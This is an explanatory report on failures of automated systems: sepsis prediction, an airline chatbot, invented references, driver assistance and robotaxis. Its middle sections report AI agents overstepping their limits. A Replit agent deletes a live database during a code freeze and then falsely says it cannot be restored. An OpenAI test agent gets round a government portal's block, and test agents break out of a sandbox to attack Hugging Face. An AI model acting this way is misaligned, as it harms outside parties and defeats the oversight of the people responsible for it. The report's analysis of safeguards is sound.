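The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 patients it flagged, 660 received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours of it. An alert might have helped the other 183. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% received prompt antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who were not treated promptly. So the model flagged roughly a fifth of the patients whose treatment came late.

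### Definitions, patients and clues in the record

Epic's developers had defined sepsis differently. They identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, when they recognised it, although they miss some cases. Billed sepsis was a proxy target, like the costs that the health-care algorithm predicted in place of illness.

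The definition of sepsis can change the result considerably. Dutta and colleagues scored the same patients with a later version of the model and checked the scores against three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and the number of cases from 2,366 to 5,832. They also cite a study of the original model by Cull and others, which used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But that study used different patients from Michigan's, so the definition may not be the only reason the results differed. Checking the Michigan patients' scores against the developers' definition would be a cleaner test.

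Differences between patients matter even when the definition stays the same. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model in the background at four US health systems using one definition of sepsis, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. These associations do not show which factor made the model worse. Medical practice may also have changed after the training data were collected, between 2013 and 2015.

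Researchers have tested the effects of record-keeping less directly. When a hospital enters vital signs or blood results later, the model's predictions are based on older information, but none of these studies measured how much that lowered the original model's accuracy.

The best-tested explanation is that some inputs reveal the answer. An antibiotic order raises the score because doctors give antibiotics to patients they believe have an infection. Researchers call this label leakage. To measure it, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They took each patient's highest score within three different periods:

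| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order, the model's precision was 5%, about the same as picking patients at random, since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) notes that data on such orders can make a model look accurate even though the data enter the record too late to help.

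The fall to 0.47 probably overstates the leakage somewhat, because moving the cut-off earlier removes other information along with the doctors' orders. Taking the highest score also tends to give long stays higher values, because they include more scores. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, whereas half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours. But clinicians need warnings in those early hours, and the model gave them almost no useful ones.

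### How many patients staff must assess

At Michigan, 6,971 flagged stays contained 843 cases of sepsis, so staff would have had to assess

6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3

patients to find one. To find one of the 183 whose antibiotics came late, they would have had to assess 38. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), that is more than six hours' work. Over the study period, the model would have flagged about 22 new patients a day.

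Healthcare Innovation reports less favourable figures from the study. Staff would need to assess 15 patients to find one case of sepsis if each patient triggers only one alert, and 109 if they reassess patients at every alert to find sepsis developing in the next four hours. The article does not explain how the researchers calculated the first figure, which does not match the 8.3 from the study's own counts. The second figure is higher mainly because one patient can trigger many alerts, most of them not followed by sepsis within four hours.

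Frequent alerts may also change how staff respond. Aquino reports Dr Isbell's estimate that staff at one teaching hospital responded to 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. MedCity News (2021) quotes a concern that the warnings caused nurses "moral distress", because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient. Habib warns of unnecessary tests and of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention. The driving experiments on rare hazards suggest that people miss more real cases when most of what they check is harmless. None of these sources measures how much staff response to Epic's alerts declines as the alerts become more frequent.

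Michigan Medicine reported that sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals increased significantly early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Covid and sepsis share some symptoms, so the model may have responded to the new disease much as fraud monitors responded to new shopping habits.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that even in this study the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

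Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which was within Epic's recommended range. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC.

A higher threshold also delays the alert. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) tested Epic's model at thresholds of 8 to 10. Clinicians had typically ordered antibiotics or blood cultures 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. The model could have identified only 13 to 20% of patients before clinicians acted and early enough to be useful.

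Epic has a stronger case about the alternatives to its model. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* explains that hospitals previously screened patients with a short list of inflammation signs that women in labour could also show. It claims that Epic's model identified more patients correctly with fewer alerts. The 183 patients who were treated late also support Epic's case, although an alert would have helped them only if someone had acted on it.

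### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own patients, and its target is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ damage, instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems after it went live:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
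| AUC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the progress, because the new study includes people who visited an emergency department and went home, and most of them are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and found an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It is fairer to compare the new version with the original model on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, the original model's precision was 7 to 14%, about half that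 of the new version.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions, though its inputs still include medicines. At the four health systems, counting only scores from before clinicians acted reduced the AUC by at most 0.03. But when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of average precision rose.

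Each hospital still has to choose its own threshold. If Michigan copied Emory's 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan also had no reliable early score for many patients, because the model needs a blood count to work properly in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for that reason, and 10 to 20% elsewhere. The AUCs may also be slightly too high, since live alerts can prompt the antibiotics and cultures that later make a patient count as septic. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from staff.

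At a threshold of 9, the version at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find each one. The work per case was nearly the same as at Michigan in 2021, but a much larger share of cases was caught. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

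*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to applying the figure to the new version, but in August 2025 Epic said more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, compared with 95 on the new one.

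### A trial in the emergency department

The original model also had a favourable result. Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth in Cleveland and his colleagues ran a randomised trial in an emergency department and reported in 2022 that patients received antibiotics sooner when staff had the model's alerts. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* contrasts this trial with the Michigan study.

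The software was the same, so something else must explain the difference. In Cleveland the alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, and Tarabichi describes the model as "baked into" the staff's response. A pharmacist who knows that a patient may have sepsis can get the antibiotics ready. Sepsis may also be easier to predict in emergency patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the new version's AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

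Using the model in an emergency department does not by itself ensure good performance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the original model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

The Michigan study measured how well the score distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it, while the Cleveland study measured whether alerts sped up treatment. Both results can be right, because a mediocre alert can still speed up care for the patients it flags if someone is ready to respond.

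Random allocation makes the Cleveland result more convincing than a comparison of death rates before and after a hospital introduces alerts. Cull and others made such a comparison and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die, and that the hospital then starts recording 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die. The recorded death rate would fall from 20% to about 15% even if the alerts saved no one.

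AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, found that sepsis alerts in general had no demonstrated effect on adults' care, length of stay or deaths. It rated the strength of the evidence as low or insufficient in every setting, so the alerts may still have a benefit. The 2026 studies of Epic's new version did not measure whether it reduced deaths.

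## Chatbots and software agents acting for a business

The sepsis model could only raise an alert, which a nurse or doctor then had to act on. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the customer, and a software agent can delete a file or enter a website before anyone reviews the action. The documented harm ranges from a few hundred dollars that an airline owed a bereaved customer to a break-in at a government health portal.

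### How a language model writes, and what tools add

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, and picks one. It learned these probabilities from vast amounts of text, and its developers then adjusted them to favour answers that people rate as helpful. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or matches a company's policy.

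Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot when to apply for a refund. This airline accepts requests only before travel, but many others allow 90 days. The model might give "within 90 days" a probability of 60% and "before you travel" 30% (the numbers are invented), and both answers would read equally well. If the airline adds its own policy page to the model's input, the probability of the right answer might rise to 98%. Out of 10,000 customers who ask, 200 would still get the wrong answer. To prevent those errors, the airline needs a separate check, or fixed wording for questions about money.

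An agent works in the same way, except that the program around the model treats some of its output as commands. The program runs each command, adds the result to the text and has the model produce the next step. This makes instructions and permissions very different safeguards. An instruction such as "change nothing" is only more text for the model, and makes a forbidden command less likely. A permission is a rule in the surrounding software, which can refuse the command whatever the model produces. If an instruction leaves a 0.1% chance of a forbidden command at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

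1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Withdrawing the permission reduces that to zero, as long as the software that enforces it has no flaw.

### Air Canada's refund advice

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to a screenshot quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

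Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site. Rivers said it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

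He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the ruling give a difference of C$670.88, but the ruling contains two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so an employee may have written the answer in advance. If so, the error was an ordinary contradiction between two parts of a website. The airline would have been just as liable, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

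### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 the Australian government published Deloitte Australia's review of an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The government had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in the references, and a journalist took up his concerns. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations passed the journalist's questions about court cases to Deloitte on 27 August, according to emails the department later released.

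Deloitte's report contained three academic references to nonexistent works and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The corrected version, which the department put online on 3 October, dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The counts may differ because one invented work can appear in several footnotes.

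The new version also had an appendix on the use of AI, which Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes. Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for part of the report, and the department had licensed and hosted the tool. The appendix did not say that the tool had invented the references, and Paoli (2025) and Newsday (2025) call the errors "alleged" or "apparent" products of AI. The tool probably did invent them, though, because references have a fixed form that a language model can easily fill with plausible details. The journalist's query, which is also among the emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, listed a book under the name of the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with a publisher, year and page numbers.

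Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. Both Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge was less sure, because in some places five or more new references had replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. The problem he raised is more serious than the false footnotes, because finding real references afterwards does not show that anyone consulted them before making the claim.

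### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting daily about his progress on X. Replit also hosts its customers' projects. The agent could write and run code and change the app's database, which held live business records.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without his approval, but the agent ran commands that deleted the data. According to a message from the agent that Lemkin posted, the records covered 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent's output then stated that the records could not be restored, but Lemkin restored them with Replit's rollback function.

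Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database while working on development. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. His account and Lemkin's agree on the main events, but neither establishes why the model produced the commands. The agent wrote in another message that it had "panicked", but the model generated that explanation afterwards, as it does any other text, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

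Software companies normally keep a test database separate from the live one, so that a mistake during development destroys only test data. Replit had not separated them automatically, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. After the deletion, Masad announced that Replit was introducing automatic separation. The company was also working on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without it changing their code.

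Automatic separation would have protected Lemkin's records even if the model had produced the same commands. It guards against human mistakes too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's live database, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said this happened "during an internal evaluation", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. No customer was using the agent, and OpenAI's staff were not using it for their own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the model was unreleased. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's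 chief strategy officer, used the slightly broader phrase "internal training and evaluation" in his apology to an Australian parliamentary committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Unlike most tests, this one could affect outsiders because the agent had access to the open internet. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

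The OpenAI agent's task was to research public spending on health care. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, the portal blocked the agent from certain information and the agent got round the restriction. OpenAI's review found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, Anthony Albanese confirmed that the agent had accessed non-public files. He said the government had no evidence of a wider break-in and did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

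Marles called the impact "relatively minor". That is probably right, but the public cannot check it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the government published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings.

Marles described the agent's dealings with three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". But documents the government later released to parliament describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute, shortly before the agent turned to the Medicare portal. That attempt was hardly normal use, though both accounts can be true if the agent obtained only public data from the institute.

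### Why Australia learned of it 83 days later

The documents released to parliament, which Information Age summarised, allow a fairly exact timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
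| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI noticed the access only when it reviewed "billions" of past test and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July.

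OpenAI attributed the next delay, of about a month, to "validating and investigating the facts". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also explained that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That explains why they did not call a minister, but it does not account for the delay. OpenAI could have reported what it knew in August and sent the details later. Kwon told the committee that the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident.

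The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which agency staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia had not detected the access on its own, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack also began in a test, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents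 seemed to have attacked mainly to work out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The company under attack noticed first, by a matter of days. In the Australian case, neither side noticed at the time, and the incident stayed hidden for weeks.

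### Permissions and actions that nobody can undo

A model's error was only part of what went wrong in these cases:

| Case | Error in the output | Permission that was too broad | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Wrong refund rule, from software of unknown type | The chatbot could state refund terms without approval | Two parts of the website contradicted each other |
| Deloitte | Invented references, probably from a language model | None | Checks before publication missed them |
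| Replit | Deletion during a freeze, and a false statement about recovery | The agent could change the live database | No separate test database |
| Medicare portal | Getting round a refusal | Open internet access in a test | A weakness in an old government portal |
| Hugging Face | An attack on an outside company | None intended | The sandbox did not contain the agents |

A better model would make the errors in the second column rarer. The other two columns determine how much damage each remaining error does. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a year and one in every 1,000 ends in a wrongful deletion. That makes 10 deletions. If backups recover the data 95% of the time, the company permanently loses data

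10 × 0.05 = 0.5

times a year, or once every two years. To get the same result without backups, it would need a model that made 20 times fewer errors.

Backups do not help with every action. A company cannot recall an email once the customer has read it, or undo an outside agent's access to a confidential file. The company has to block such actions or require a person to approve them first. Approval works best for a few important actions, because someone who must approve 200 commands a day may soon stop reading them, like the drivers who stopped watching the road. The surrounding software, rather than the model, should decide which commands need approval, because a model that wrongly deletes a database may also wrongly classify the deletion as harmless.

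Narrow permissions limit the useful work an agent can do. A coding agent that can only read a database cannot repair it, and a research agent without internet access cannot look anything up. Giving a coding agent a full copy of the database avoids most of this problem, since it can work on the copy and a person can apply the changes to the live version. An agent that needs the internet is harder to confine, because the websites it visits belong to other people and may have their own weaknesses.

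### Newer models and safeguards

Newer language models seem to make fewer factual errors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed that the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, the model behind the tool in the Deloitte case. If 10 answers in 100 had contained an error before, five or six still would. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests on general questions, so it may not apply to an airline's refund rules or legal references.

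The evidence on agents in 2026 shows that serious errors still happen but not how often. OpenAI found the Medicare access among billions of runs, but many of those runs probably had no reason to visit an outside website, so the total is a poor guide to the risk when an agent does visit one. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the Australian committee that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar access to Australian government sites. That is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic did the search itself and the result concerns only one country's government.

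The evidence is clearer that safeguards have made OpenAI quicker to respond. Kwon told the committee on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they are not meant to. He said this monitoring let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. But the alarm had not prevented that hack, which happened the week before the hearing and more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

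## How failures are reported, and repairs that did not hold

OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching its own records, and Australia learned of it because OpenAI sent an email. Car makers in the US have less choice, because NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them to report certain crashes since 2021. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about, and some failures, such as rolling stops, usually involve no crash.

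### Which crashes reach the regulator

A manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, deployed an airbag, or required a vehicle to be towed. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, as Autopilot did at emergency scenes, but it also covers crashes in which the system played no part.

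The maker must report a crash within five days of learning about it. The NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash only when investigators asked about it. Both cars could send data to Ford over the mobile network, but the data did not include whether an airbag had deployed. Ford's cars can also call the emergency services after a crash if the driver has switched that function on. Only the car in Philadelphia made such a call, and the data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was active.

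From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 reports on Level 2 crashes. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the industry's total, and nine makers filed fewer than 10 each. Tesla named telematics as its source in 83% of its reports. Ford named it in two, and in one of those the driver had actually told Ford about the crash.

These counts can't show whose system is safer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more crash data as they drive. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large makers had Level 2 capability, so the NTSB doubted that differences between the systems alone explained such a wide gap in the counts. It concluded that makers probably underreport these crashes, and asked NHTSA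 to require that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their maker of crashes.

Tesla's own data have a large gap too, because they come mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. NHTSA reports that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If the same were true of Autopilot crashes, Tesla might never receive a signal from the other 82%. The true gap may be smaller, because airbags probably deploy more often at the highway speeds where drivers use Autopilot. Still, NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed.

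The gap also affects Tesla's advertised safety figures, which are usually given as miles driven per such deployment. Comparing them with a rate based on all police-reported crashes would make Autopilot look more than five times safer (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6) even if it had no effect on safety.

### Complaints, courts, journalists and databases

Other routes catch some of what the reporting order misses:

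| Route | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | Phantom braking in Teslas | Drivers who died, did not notice or did not complain |
| Courts | Air Canada's refund advice | Small losses, and disputes that end in a private settlement |
| Journalists | Robotaxis passing school buses | Events without a witness or a video |
| Public incident databases | Collections such as the AI Incident Database | Whatever the press did not cover |

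Complaints to NHTSA contributed little to its Autopilot investigation. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 12 complaints among the sources for the 467 crashes it counted. Media reports and reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order accounted for 421, and Tesla's records for 259, but many crashes appeared in more than one source.

Court cases can bring out evidence that nobody else has obtained, but they are slow and rare. Landymore's *Government Tells Tesla That This Is Definitely the Last Time* mentions a $329 million award against Tesla over a woman's death in an Autopilot crash, which the company was still contesting. Incident databases help researchers find cases, but they cannot give a failure rate because their compilers do not know how often people used each system without trouble.

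In late 2024, advisers to the incoming Trump administration recommended repealing NHTSA's crash-reporting order because it demanded "excessive" data, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Engadget. NHTSA kept the order but amended it in June 2025. One change gave makers five days to report even fatal crashes, which they previously had to report within one day.

### What Tesla leaves out of its public reports

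NHTSA publishes most of what companies file, but Tesla redacts the parts that would explain a crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that virtually all of Tesla's reports withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to work. Tesla classes these details as confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

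The redactions hide these details from the public but not from NHTSA, which used Tesla's descriptions in its Autopilot investigation. Other large makers publish their engineers' accounts of crashes, although a rival might learn something from them. The redactions may even hurt Tesla, since NHTSA found the other vehicle at fault in many of the crashes it reviewed. Withholding the software version also prevents outsiders from telling whether a crash happened before or after a repair.

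Lambert works around some of the redactions by matching the place, vehicle and time in each report to crashes in the local news. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe later results from a similar investigation. A match shows that Tesla reported the system as engaged, not that the system caused the crash. The redacted descriptions matter most where the car did something unusual. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

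### The Autopilot repair

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive enough. According to the filing, which webBikeWorld quotes, Tesla acted "while not concurring" with that analysis, in order to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update, which Teslarati describes using Tesla's own list. Depending on the car's hardware, it included:

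- more prominent visual warnings
- a simpler way to switch automatic steering on and off
- extra checks on the driver when switching it on, when using it away from controlled-access highways, and when approaching traffic lights or stop signs
- suspension from automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention

Tesla had installed the update on 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 90%, by its first quarterly report, and on 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures measure how many cars have the new software, not whether drivers now watch the road.

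NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, little more than four months after Tesla filed the recall. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) gives several reasons. NHTSA had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the recall update. Tesla had said that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

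In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA divided the 20 crashes into the same groups as before: nine in which the front of the car hit something, six involving loss of grip, and five in which the driver had apparently switched off the steering by accident. The update had not eliminated any of the three types, but it may have made them less frequent. NHTSA counted 216 such crashes in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, while the 20 crashes after the update occurred over a little more than four months, or fewer than five a month. That comparison probably overstates any improvement, because many cars did not receive the update at once, some crashes reach NHTSA late, and the count was preliminary. Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

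NHTSA's test is better evidence against the repair. With the car's camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. But the car presumably had to rely on the steering wheel to monitor attention, which is the weaker of the two methods, so the test does not show how well the camera worked when uncovered.

Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first response to NHTSA, in July 2024, so the agency published none of it (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024)). In late August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to send some attachments. The agency does not seem to have announced an outcome since then. By November 2026, the query had been open for more than 30 months, against a target of eight months.

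### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district in Texas then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

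The crash-reporting order would not have revealed any of these incidents, because the cars hit nobody. NHTSA learned of them from a broadcast and a school district, and thought there had probably been others.

Waymo's recall filing explains the cause unusually clearly. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, which quotes the filing, Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A car could stop correctly for a school bus, then drive on because it calculated that it might be in the bus's way. The car had detected the bus, so the fault was in its planning, where two reasonable rules conflicted and the wrong one took priority. The affected software dated from 20 August 2025, around the start of the school year.

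| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo releases software meant to correct the fault |
| 17 November 2025 | All affected cars have the update |
| 1 December 2025 | Austin's count reaches 20, and the district publishes its videos |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 2026 | A remote worker reportedly makes an error in another incident |
| March 2026 | Waymo reports no citations after this month |
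| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the November updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). Austin officials disagreed, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that they counted at least five violations after Waymo had told them the problem was fixed. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, reports at least one violation after 17 November. The counts may differ because the officials were counting from an earlier assurance.

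Austin's school district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district about the risk.

The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the agency's total includes the 25 violations from Austin and Atlanta, about 25 or more others must have happened after the repair. If reports of the remote worker's error in January are right, better driving software could not have prevented every case, because some decisions depended on a person. Engadget reports that the NTSB began its own investigation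 that year.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the November update failed and later changes worked. A rough calculation supports Waymo here. In November 2025 its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin during term, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Leaving out the summer holiday, there were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded

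1.5 × 20 = 30

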